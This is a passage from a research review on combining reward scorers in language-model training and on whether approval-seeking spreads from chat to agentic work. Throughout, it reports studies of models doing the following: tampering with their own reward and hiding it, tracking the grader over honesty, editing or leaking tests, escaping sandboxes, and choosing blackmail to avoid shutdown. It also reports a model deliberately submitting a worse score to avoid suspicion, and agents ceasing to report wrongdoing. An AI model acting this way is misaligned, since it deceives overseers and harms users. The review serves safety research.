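The merged model kept most of both experts' abilities and exceeded them on several tests. In the last row, which is the most relevant to honesty, the agentic expert scored far below the alignment expert, which had trained on the abstention reward, but the merged model did as well as the alignment expert. Copying an expert trained mostly to complete tasks evidently did not erase what the model had learned about recognizing what it didn't know, at least on factual questions.

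The comparison includes no model trained on all the rewards at once, so it does not show that separate experts work better than one mixed run. Some of the gain over the experts may come from the additional training during the merger.

Reflection also looked for what it calls split-braining, where the merged model behaves like one expert or the other depending on what the prompt looks like. It placed hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant loss in reasoning. But the models sometimes did not respond to small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment expert. This is a reason for caution about the result on factual questions, because the model may fall back on the agentic expert's behavior when a prompt looks like a coding task. Reflection's mixed prompts tested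 reasoning but did not test whether the model would abstain.

### What the accounts leave out

The table compares the recipes. It includes the GPT-4o update, although OpenAI describes its rewards only in general terms.

| Model | Scorers | How they combine | Problem or change reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Signals for correctness, safety, users' liking and more, plus thumbs data | Weighted together | Sycophancy, then withdrawal |
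| DeepSeek-V3 | Programs and a reward model | Routed by question type | Risk of reward hacking |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Programs, helpfulness and safety models, language reward | Routed, with the language reward added | Preference rewards limited to the last 400 steps |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Programs and rubric graders | Training on specialists' data, then routed in one mixed stage | DeepSeek replaced the mixed stage in V4 |
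| DeepSeek-V4 | Programs and a rubric-guided generative grader | Separate experts, then distillation | Loss of performance attributed to mixed training |
| Beam | Programs, rubrics and a generative preference model | Two experts, with some combined rewards, then distillation | Follow-up questions spread, and the policy exploited rewards |

None of these accounts gives enough detail to calculate the effective weight of each scorer. DeepSeek's formula for R1 adds the rewards without coefficients, but their effective weights would also depend on the spread of each reward. Its formula for V4 includes a weight for each expert, which DeepSeek says usually reflects the expert's importance, but it doesn't give the values. OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of its signals. Reflection gives more detail about which expert supervised which tasks than about the size of its penalties.

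Controlled comparisons are also scarce. The clearest exception is DeepSeek's test of the language reward, which used a model about a hundredth of the size of R1. Developers usually change several things between versions, as Reflection did when it replaced both the judges and the comparison answers, so the resulting improvement is hard to attribute to any one change. Developers also have little reason to train a full-scale model with a reward they already believe to be harmful, though that may be the most informative comparison for outsiders.

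The most important omission is any measurement of honesty. The benchmarks that DeepSeek used to compare stages of R1 include two sets of factual questions, but these count only correct answers, so they do not show whether the final preference rewards made the model more willing to bluff or to agree with a mistaken user. DeepSeek already scored five versions of the model on 21 measures, so measuring how often each version abstained or gave in to wrong corrections would have taken little extra work. Scoring the model at step 1,300 as well would have shown what the preference rewards changed.

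## Whether approval-seeking learned in chat reaches agentic tasks

In Reflection's training run, a habit of asking questions apparently spread from tool-use tasks to ordinary conversation. Approval-seeking might spread in the opposite direction, so that a model that learns to please people in conversation also tries to please them when it reports on work it did with tools. The reader often can't see that work, so a false claim of success may go unnoticed for a long time.

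The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* explains how approval-seeking learned in chat could reach agentic tasks. An agent trained with a reward model that favours agreement may build a user's flawed reasoning into its plan, or pass on only the tool results that fit the user's view. Each of the three steps in this explanation needs its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence it needs |
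|---|---|
| A preference model gives pleasing replies higher scores in chat | Scores for pairs of replies that differ only in whether they please the user |
| The policy learns a general habit of seeking approval | A comparison of models trained with and without that preference model, on topics absent from the training |
| The habit appears in agentic tasks | The same comparison on tasks with tools, with the same verifiers in both runs and some record of what the model knew when it wrote its report |

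The first step has fair support, although the preference for agreement varies a lot in strength between datasets. The other two are harder to establish. Most commercial models have trained on both chat and agentic tasks, so a sycophantic agent could have learned the habit from either. The record of what the model knew matters because an agent that says its program works, and wrongly believes it, is mistaken rather than dishonest.

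### From flattery to reward tampering

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early experiment on the second and third steps. The researchers trained a model on a series of environments that each gave it an opportunity to cheat. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete. The researchers then tested the model in a setting they never trained it in, where it had access to a copy of its own training code and could rewrite the function that calculated its reward.

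The model trained on the curriculum tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%), and in seven of those it also hid the tampering. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, we would expect about 137 cases, so chance can't explain the difference.

The checklist result is more relevant to the hypothesis than the tampering result. Models that had learned to be sycophantic altered the checklist without any training on it, so flattery in conversation led to a false record of finished work. The 0.14% is the rate of tampering after the whole curriculum, which included much worse cheating than flattery, so it doesn't measure the step from flattery to altering the checklist.

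The researchers then trained the sycophancy away, and tampering fell substantially but not to zero. This is some evidence that the two behaviours share a cause. The retraining may instead have improved the model's behaviour in general, with no specific link between sycophancy and tampering. Adding ordinary training with a preference model meant to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers did not significantly change the tampering rate.

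The experiment shows that such transfer can happen, but it gives little evidence of how often it happens in commercial runs. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a hidden scratchpad for planning. Because they rewarded the initial sycophancy on purpose, the experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary preference model would teach enough sycophancy to start the same progression.

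### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model may also learn to seek the approval of whatever scores it, whether or not that pleases the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and defines it as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that targeted only capabilities and included no safety training.

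Reward-seeking is difficult to observe because a model that tries to satisfy the grader and one that tries to satisfy its developer act identically whenever the two agree. The researchers therefore created a disagreement by training the model on thousands of invented news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents that presented the preferences of the grader and another party as fact. They did not just describe the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the description or recognise a test. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

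Each experiment needs two copies of the model. One learns that grader $G$ rewards some behaviour $f$ while the other party $D$ wants the opposite, and the second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy shows the behaviour, the measure is

$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\, R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\, R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where the logit of a rate is its log-odds. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The opposition between the two parties is essential. In earlier trials, the documents covered only one party, and models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader might then have been trying to please the user.

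In the honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column applies the formula to the two rates.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in log-odds |
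|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents. That rate fell to 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so its honesty had come to depend heavily on what it expected to earn reward. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, where the model had to falsify figures in regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences.

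Another test measured which of two parties the model followed on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, at four checkpoints and on 14 sets of tasks. The model's tendency to follow the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or European law rose during training. When the grader was not one of the two parties, the gap between them changed comparatively little. The shift towards the grader was clear on short Python problems but mixed on a set of more realistic agentic programming exercises.

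The model's deference to users hardly grew relative to its deference to leadership. This counts against the transfer hypothesis, since it should have grown more if training had made the model generally eager to please the people it talks to. The growth in deference was specific to the grader, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on outcomes is the main cause.

A model that tracks its grader this closely might carry less of its chat behaviour into coding than a model with a simple habit of flattery. In a routed run, it could learn to flatter in conversation, where a preference model scores it, and to pass the tests in code. Højmark and colleagues allow that a model may rely on user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training environments. Flattery would then reach an agentic report only if the model expected something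 like a preference model to score it.

These results come from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short tasks. Training on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways. In the promise test, for example, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break promises much less often than it originally did, probably because they drew attention to honesty. But a general side effect like this can't easily explain why the gap between the two copies was so much larger late in training.

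### Test hacking without a preference model

The same method gives evidence about verifiers that a policy can cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks with unit tests as the only check, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. On short Python tasks, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

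Højmark and colleagues also cite two studies from 2025 in which training on overt reward hacking increased misbehaviour on unrelated prompts. A result for o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, bears more directly on false reporting, because the model's deception about tools rose during training that taught it to hack tests. Test hacking exploits a fault in a verifier, so an agent can apparently become less truthful about its tools without any new reward for pleasing replies. This fits the earlier experiments in which a policy learned to call buggy code correct because no program could check the claim.

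Commercial models can show similar behaviour. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, which evaluates models before release, detected a higher cheating rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model on one of its standard test set-ups. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. This is good evidence that the model pays attention to how it is scored, but it doesn't show whether chat training contributed.

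### Agents that accept a wrong plan

Approval-seeking could also lead an agent to carry out a user's bad idea. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured this by adding bad advice to existing tests. For most of the tests, a language model that had seen the right answer wrote plausible but wrong advice, such as the wrong file to edit, and the researchers appended it to the task. They phrased it as a suggestion ("I think the issue is in...") and left the task and its grading unchanged, so an agent could ignore the advice and still earn full marks.

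The table shows how much each model's score fell, as a percentage of its score without the advice. Tau²-bench simulates customer service, Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains difficult academic questions that each need one answer and no tools.

| Model | Tau²-bench | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Terminal-Bench | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −25.9 | −10.9 | −46.7 | −11.2 |
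| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −37.2 | −9.2 | −34.4 | −11.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −26.5 | −10.5 | −20.0 | −6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −11.2 | −16.1 | −9.1 | −8.7 |
| GPT 5.5 | −22.7 | −20.5 | −24.2 | −15.9 |

The models' order varies across the columns more than we might expect if a single general habit caused all these losses. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted bad advice best on the academic questions but came second to last in customer service, and Claude Opus 4.8 did best in customer service but second worst on software repair. However, the tests differ in difficulty and in how the researchers produced the advice, so results from five models can't establish whether a single habit is responsible.

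Wu and colleagues also examined why the agents complied. They used a language model to find passages in the agents' reasoning where the agents followed the bad advice, and to sort those passages by type. In 54% to 89% of the passages, depending on the model, the agent treated the suggestion as fact. It appealed to the user's authority in 2% to 10%, and in another 2% to 19% it expressed doubt but complied anyway. Most of this looks more like carelessness than a wish to please, although a model trained to agree may not write down a reason for agreeing.

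The customer-service tests are more troubling because the agents sometimes didn't mention a problem they had already noticed. In about 92% of conversations, they recognised the problem with the user's request in their private reasoning. Among those conversations, the three Gemini models did not tell the user they disagreed in 23%, 34% and 31%. When the simulated user was more insistent and the researchers told the agent to expect this and defend its reasoning, the figures fell to between 8% and 10%.

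Agents can also check advice in a way that a chat model usually can't. On SWE-bench Verified, even agents instructed always to follow the bad suggestion solved between 50% and 61% of the tasks, because they ran tests and corrected themselves. Tools can therefore help an agent recover after it sycophantically accepts bad advice, at least when a test can expose the mistake.

Related work studies longer-lasting effects of agreement. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) examines coding agents that comply too readily with requests to restructure code, which it treats as the coding counterpart of sycophancy. It notes that existing coding benchmarks mainly reward solving the problem and give no credit for leaving good code alone. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests whether an agent that has stored a user's claim in its memory keeps endorsing the claim in later answers when the user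 hasn't asked for an endorsement.

### Agents that accept false blame

An agent may also give in to a false complaint after finishing its work correctly. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, built 365 tasks in which a later message falsely blames the agent's correct work for a problem. In one, a manager blames a website's security certificate setting for an error. The agent finds no replacement for the setting and recognises that removing it would cut off secure access, but removes it anyway and causes an outage.

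The workspace contains records that support the existing work, but the evidence that would disprove the accusation is in an outside system the agent can't reach. The right response is to leave the work unchanged and ask for it. Mao and colleagues measured the damage by replaying a fixed set of events on the final result. In the certificate task, these events were 60 attempts at a secure connection, all of which fail once the agent has removed the setting.

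To separate ignorance from giving in, they calculated

$$\text{CDC} = 100 \times \text{mean}\big[h_i(1 - e_i)\big]$$

where $h_i$ is the share of events that fail after run $i$, and $e_i$ is 0 if the agent cited the supporting evidence before it changed anything and 1 if it ignored the evidence. An agent that cites the approval record and then removes the certificate contributes the full 1 to the mean. One that removes it without looking contributes nothing, although the outage is the same.

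The researchers tested 14 recent models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The worst, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged correct work in 60.06% of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and then make the harmful change, while stronger ones often made it after finding evidence that the work was right. Pressure from someone in authority was especially risky. The behaviour depends on more than the model's weights, since the same model behaved differently in other coding tools and an automatic check that blocked risky changes reduced the damage by 74%.

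The accusation tests look like better evidence for approval-seeking than false success reports do. A model that had merely learned to overstate its achievements would also report false successes, but it would defend its work too strongly when accused. A model that seeks approval might claim success when the user hopes for it and falsely admit fault when the user is angry.

But training with verifiers could also produce this behaviour. In DeepSeek's software-repair data, for example, every problem has a known fix, so every complaint is justified and an agent that leaves the code alone gets no reward. A policy trained on such data would learn to act on complaints even without a preference model. User suggestions in real bug reports are probably right more often than not, so verifiers may also reward agents for trusting them. Neither study compares models trained with and without a preference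 model, so neither shows which scorer was responsible.

### Training that carried over from chat to tools

Anthropic has published evidence about the gap between chat and agentic training, although it concerns behaviour worse than false reporting. Its tests of *agentic misalignment* give a model that can use tools an ethical dilemma, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 sometimes chose blackmail and which training would prevent it.

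They considered three possible causes: the training in helpful, honest and harmless behaviour might have rewarded the wrong thing, the capability training might have spread bad habits, or the safety training might have left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. The great majority of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools, which had been enough for models used in chat but did not cover agents.

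Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted temptation in similar dilemmas lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of them brought it to about 1%. Selecting examples with Anthropic's preference model worked even worse than selecting them with a prompted language model. Kutasov and colleagues think that the preference model of the time, like Claude itself, was poor at judging what counted as good behaviour in this setting.

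A dataset of 3 million tokens worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, which had 85 million. In the smaller dataset, a *user* faces the dilemma, and the model gives careful advice in an ordinary conversation. The model trained on it also did better in a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test generalised less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

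These results show that lessons from chat can carry over to agentic tasks, as the transfer hypothesis requires. But this transfer isn't automatic, since Claude 4's ordinary chat training had not carried over well enough. Explanations of why some actions are better than others carried over best. A preference model that rewards a pleasant tone provides no such explanation, so it may teach a narrower habit, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test that.

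The model also improved faster on the agentic dilemmas when some of the chat environments used for safety training included tool descriptions, which it never needed, and more varied system prompts. This supports the idea that a policy can treat chat and agentic work as different situations, and that chat training affects agents more when the chat prompts resemble agentic ones.

The evidence against the other two causes is weaker. It includes an experiment in which alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, but that experiment used only environments aimed at harmlessness, which are the most likely to improve alignment. It doesn't show how a large mixture of coding tasks and preference rewards would have affected alignment. Kutasov and colleagues also say their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it.

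### What recent system cards add

Anthropic's recent system cards (reports on a model's pre-release tests) and announcements describe falling rates of some kinds of agentic misbehaviour. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, similar to that of Opus 4.8. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic also tested more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the agent. Most of the tasks could be completed only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

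Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The late o3 checkpoint shows why. A model whose honesty depends on what it thinks the grader wants could do very well on honesty tests it recognises, and worse when it believes nobody is checking.

Claude models also show signs of attention to graders. Højmark and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. Højmark and colleagues also describe an incident in which Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access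 to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious.

Performance in chat does not reliably predict performance with tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports standard safety results broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. But in agentic tests without the usual production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. Refusing a harmful request is different from telling the truth about one's work, but both depend on training that carries over between chat and agentic tasks.

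Agents can also leave work unfinished for reasons unrelated to approval. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report, gives figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card. On open research problems of medium difficulty, the model stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions. In programming tests, it left feasible work undone in 6% to 13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. An Anthropic spokesman suggested that users' complaints about unfinished tasks may reflect excessive caution, because the model sometimes invents rules for itself during long tasks and follows them too strictly. These figures count unfinished work, not false reports, so they can include agents that stopped early and honestly said so.

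Poor judgement is another possible cause of misleading reports. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the same system card on a biology exercise in which the model overestimated how original minor variations on existing work were. The model could wrongly tell a user that such a variation was a breakthrough, and delight the user, without trying to please them.

### Telling the explanations apart

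Faulty verifiers have the best experimental support as a cause of models' false claims of success. Training on hackable tests made two open models more sensitive to the grader, and o3-mini became more deceptive about tools under similar training. The main direct evidence that approval-seeking learned in chat spreads to agentic tasks comes from Anthropic's curriculum, in which researchers deliberately rewarded sycophancy.

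Some agent errors are honest mistakes, particularly when an agent treats a user's suggestion as fact. But honest mistakes don't explain the customer-service agents that recognised a problem and kept quiet, or the agents that cited evidence for their work and then damaged it. A gap in honesty training could explain those cases, as could a learned habit of pleasing the user. The two may well occur together, because a model without the relevant honesty training can fall back on habits it has already learned.

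An experiment could test whether false claims of success come from a habit learned in chat or from a faulty verifier by training four copies of one model. Two would train on conversations scored by a preference model, and the other two on the same conversations scored only for accuracy. Within each pair, one copy's coding verifier would check only test results, and the other's would also check whether the final report matched them. The invented figures below show how often each copy might claim success after failing at a new kind of agentic task.

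| Chat scorer | Verifier checks only test results | Verifier also checks the report |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 20% | 5% |
| Preference model | 35% | 20% |

In this example, the preference model adds 15 percentage points in both columns, so the habit reaches agentic tasks even when the verifier checks the report. If the bottom right figure were 5% instead of 20%, the preference model would do harm only when the verifier didn't check the report, and a developer could fix the problem without changing the chat training. If both rows were the same, the transfer hypothesis would be wrong for that model. The researchers would also need to examine the model's reasoning or internal activity for signs that it had detected its failure, since the table counts honest mistakes as well as lies.

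## What small experiments can show about production runs

A university team could afford to train four copies of a model with different chat scorers and verifiers. Sceptics would raise the common objection that academic runs use one reward and so cannot show how scorers interact in production.

### How far the one-reward claim holds

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Where and What to Reward?* that production pipelines often combine verifiers with preference models, while controlled studies typically examine them separately. Many studies that cover several subjects still use one kind of reward. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 for any other in every domain.

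*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) also used verifiable rewards. Training on maths raised the average puzzle score from 9.07% to as much as 24.08% but made coding performance worse. A run with one reward can therefore show that training on one task affects another, but not how two scorers affect each other.

Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on five datasets, one at a time, each with its own adapter (a small set of extra weights). The adapter trained on documents, without access to API tools, gained 8.0 points on AutomationBench, a test outside its training tasks. Because no run combined the datasets, the experiment could not show interference between them, despite the model's size.

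Published research does contain mixed runs, so the claim is false if it means that there are none. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* combined a verifier with a preference model, and the prompt-level hybrid reward applied rubric, holistic and code scores to the same answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained on fully and partly verifiable tasks in one GRPO loop. Companies took part in some of this work, but Yin and colleagues, who all work at the University of California, Riverside, also included mixed runs in their experiments.

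### Measuring an interaction

A single number, the interaction, can summarise how a mixed run compares with runs that use each scorer alone. For a verifier $V$ and a preference model $P$, the two-scorer interaction is

$$I_{VP} = S_{VP} - S_V - S_P + S_0$$

where $S_0$ is the starting model's score on some test, $S_V$ and $S_P$ are the scores after training with one scorer, and $S_{VP}$ is the score after training with both.

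Suppose a model scores 70 on an honesty test before training, 66 after training with the verifier alone, and 64 after training with the preference model alone. The verifier lowers the score by 4 points and the preference model by 6, so a run that uses both would score 60 if the effects added up. If it scores 52, the interaction is −8 points.

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured the interaction between two kinds of information given to a model that writes rubrics. The baseline scored 60.79. Adding one kind raised the score to 61.39, adding the other raised it to 62.25, and adding both raised it to 65.02. The gain from adding both was 2.17 points larger than the sum of the separate gains.

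The Riverside experiments provide the data to do this calculation for a verifier and a preference model. In separate 60-iteration runs, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 maths problems scored by a verifier, on 5,000 chat prompts scored by a Skywork preference model, and on an equal mixture of the two, in which each half kept its own scorer. They used PPO, which doesn't rescale scores within a group, so in the mixed run they divided the preference scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's. The last column shows the formula applied to their results.

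| Test | Start | Verifier alone | Preference model alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 81.0 | −6.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 | 81.7 | −25.0 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 46.5 | −40.3 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 76.3 | −40.8 |

All four interactions are negative, yet the mixed run has the best maths score. Training with either scorer alone taught the model most of what the maths and code tests measure, so adding the other could raise the scores only a little. On HumanEval, adding the two separate gains would predict a score of 106.7%, which is impossible. A negative interaction therefore indicates damage only if the mixed run also scores below the better single-scorer run. The mixed run does score lower on HumanEval, but by only two of the 164 problems.

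The smaller amount of chat training could explain the mixed run's entire shortfall on chat. The mixed run scored 14.7 points lower on AlpacaEval than the run that used the preference model alone, but it also had half as many chat prompts. Yin and colleagues also trained with the preference model alone on 3,000 chat prompts for 30 iterations, which produced about as many chat rollouts as the mixed run. That model scored 46.4, almost exactly the same as the mixed run.

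Another of their comparisons held the prompts fixed and changed only the scorer for the maths half. When the preference model scored both halves, the trained model reached 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval. When the verifier scored the maths half, the trained model reached 81.0 and 46.5, while its Arena-Hard score hardly changed. This is better evidence that the choice of scorer for maths affects chat, though the effect appeared on only one of the two chat tests, and none of the tests measured honesty.

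### What small runs leave out

A small team rarely has a commercial developer's preference data. Yin and colleagues checked their results with two smaller preference models, and the AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 54.0 with one and 53.5 with the other. All three preference models were trained on the same comparisons, so this check doesn't show how a model trained on thumbs-up clicks or new ratings from paid raters would behave. The preference for agreement varies so much between public datasets that private data could easily change the size of an interaction, or even its sign.

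The Riverside runs also did not combine long agentic tasks with chat, which Yin and colleagues leave to future work. Production runs may include many such tasks. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments covering software, finance, science and games. Copies of the model worked together as an organisation, with a "CEO" that could hire up to eight specialists. All the copies shared the same weights and reward. The environments supplied the rewards, and another language model, GLM-5.2, graded the tasks that used rubrics.

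The mix of environments kept changing during the 200 training steps. The team added environments as other developers released them, and an automatic curriculum favoured those where rewards were changing fastest. The time limit for a task rose from two hours to just over five, and the batch size grew from 200 groups of rollouts to as many as 900. Even so, Zarov and colleagues estimate that they used several orders of magnitude less reinforcement learning compute than frontier runs.

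Developers also change how they combine scorers from one model to the next. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes separate stages for verifiable rewards, software engineering and human preferences. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training the next version with verifiers and preference rewards together. A study of one fixed mix may therefore describe a recipe that the model's developer has already replaced.

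#### Verifiers that needed constant repair

The verifiers in Avalon-M1 changed too. Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Every one to three days, they examined 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for suspicious behaviour, such as unusually high scores or many sessions with the same score.

The most common fault, found in sixty environments, was leaking some form of the reference answer to the model, for example by naming hidden tests in the feedback. Other environments gave high scores for useless work. In a task to build a WebAssembly interpreter, a program that printed "error" for every input scored 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. In a compiler task, one agent stored the expected outputs in a table and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289.

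Closing one loophole often led the model to another. After the team removed solutions from the version history of one set of coding tasks, the model downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub instead in 24 of 66 audited sessions. Those 24 sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the other 42.

Faults in the training environments could ruin a study of interference. Training on hackable tests can make a model less truthful even without a preference model, so dishonesty in a mixed run might come from one bad verifier rather than from interference. Researchers should audit the environments before the study and keep them unchanged during it. If they have to repair one midway, they should restart every condition that uses it.

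#### Results that depend on when training stops

A short run can also be misleading about honesty. Zarov and colleagues tested at ten checkpoints whether their agents reported problems to humans. In one scenario, a company pressed engineers to sign a doctored safety report. At least 99% refused to sign at every checkpoint, but the share who also told the regulator fell from 68% at step 50 to between 36% and 38% around steps 165 to 170. It returned to 68% at step 190, then fell to 53% at step 200. A study would therefore have found a large drop if it had stopped at step 170, but none if it had stopped at step 190.

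In the other two scenarios, reporting fell and stayed low. When agents had a chance to take control from a human committee, they raised a concern with an independent inspector in every run at step 50, but from step 100 they did so or petitioned the committee in at most 7% of runs. When other agents proposed a cyberattack, the share of runs in which an agent alerted the evaluation team fell from 77% to zero. The agents still refused to take part in either scheme.

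Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not isolate the cause. The result suggests that researchers should test separately whether a model refuses to do wrong and whether it reports wrongdoing.

### A study of all three scorers

Three scorers can each be on or off, which gives eight combinations. The one with all three off is the starting model, so a full study has seven trained conditions: each scorer alone, each pair, and all three. Three training seeds per condition make 21 runs. (A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the prompts.)

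The study would give an interaction for each pair and a three-way interaction. If $R$ is the rubric grader,

$$I_{VPR} = (S_{VPR} - S_{VR} - S_{PR} + S_R) - I_{VP}$$

The expression in brackets is the interaction between the verifier and the preference model when the rubric grader is present. If adding a rubric that penalises false claims changes that interaction from −8 to −2, the three-way interaction is +6.

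Three seeds per condition are only just enough. The formula for the interaction between two scorers combines the averages of three trained conditions. If the standard deviation between seeds is $\sigma$, each average has variance $\sigma^2/3$, and the three variances add up to $\sigma^2$. The standard error of the interaction is therefore $\sigma$, and that of the three-way interaction is about $1.5\sigma$.

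*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents tried to improve Qwen3-4B-Base, gives a rough estimate of $\sigma$. Most standard deviations over three seeds were between one and three points, but the largest was 6.9. An interaction of −8 would be four standard errors from zero if $\sigma$ were 2, but only slightly more than one if $\sigma$ were 6.9. These figures come from capability tests, and honesty scores might vary more or less.

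Researchers should measure the variation between seeds before anything else. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that accuracy in a 35-billion-parameter fine-tune differed more between seeds than it did with any change to data or recipe the paper tested. Some behaviour varied much less than accuracy. With all three seeds, the model reasoned entirely in Greek, the target language.

The 4-billion-parameter runs at Riverside took about 20 to 27 GPU-hours each. At that rate, 21 runs would occupy one machine with eight GPUs for two to three days. Agentic tasks would take considerably more GPU time, as would using a language model to grade every rollout.

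#### Keeping everything else the same

When the rewards are summed, researchers can easily use the same prompts in every condition. The prompts can be coding questions that ask for both a program and an explanation, which all three scorers can grade. The researchers then only have to switch scorers off to vary the conditions.

In a routed run, switching off a scorer leaves its prompts without a reward. If researchers replace those prompts with more prompts for the remaining scorers, they recreate the problem in the Riverside chat results. They can avoid this by keeping the prompts in the batch and setting their advantages to zero, so that the remaining scorers grade the same prompts at the same steps in every condition. The optimiser may still enlarge the updates when part of the batch contributes nothing, so it would help to record how far the policy moves from the starting model.

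Researchers also need to control each scorer's effective weight, because adding one scorer under ordinary GRPO usually weakens the others. To prevent this, they can normalise each scorer's scores separately, multiply them by a fixed weight, and add the results without rescaling the sum.

This correction removes one way that scorers interfere under ordinary GRPO. To test the usual method, the researchers would need a second set of runs without the correction. If only those runs showed damage, the normalisation would be the likely cause, and a developer could fix it without replacing any scorer.

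### Leaving one scorer out of a large run

Running seven conditions with three seeds each would be far too expensive for most large models. A developer already training with three scorers could instead repeat the run three times, leaving out a different scorer each time.

Leaving one scorer out of the mix shows how much the model gains or loses without it, but not why. In the two-scorer example, the mixed run scored 52 and the verifier alone scored 66, so leaving out the preference model gains 14 points. Six of those points come from harm the preference model does alone, and eight come from the interaction. The total may be all a developer needs to decide whether to keep the preference model, but repairing the mix requires knowing both parts, because a better preference model might remove the six-point loss and leave the eight-point one.

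Researchers can check small and large experiments against each other. If a small study predicts that removing the preference model will gain 14 points, and the large run gains about as much, they have good reason to trust the small study's account of the cause.

### What to log during training

Final scores show that scorers interfered, but not when or how. A useful quantity to log is each scorer's share of the variation in the total reward, which determines the advantages. For scorer $k$, with weight $w_k$ and scores $r_k$,

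$$\text{share}_k = \frac{w_k \,\text{Cov}(r_k, r_{\text{total}})}{\text{Var}(r_{\text{total}})}$$

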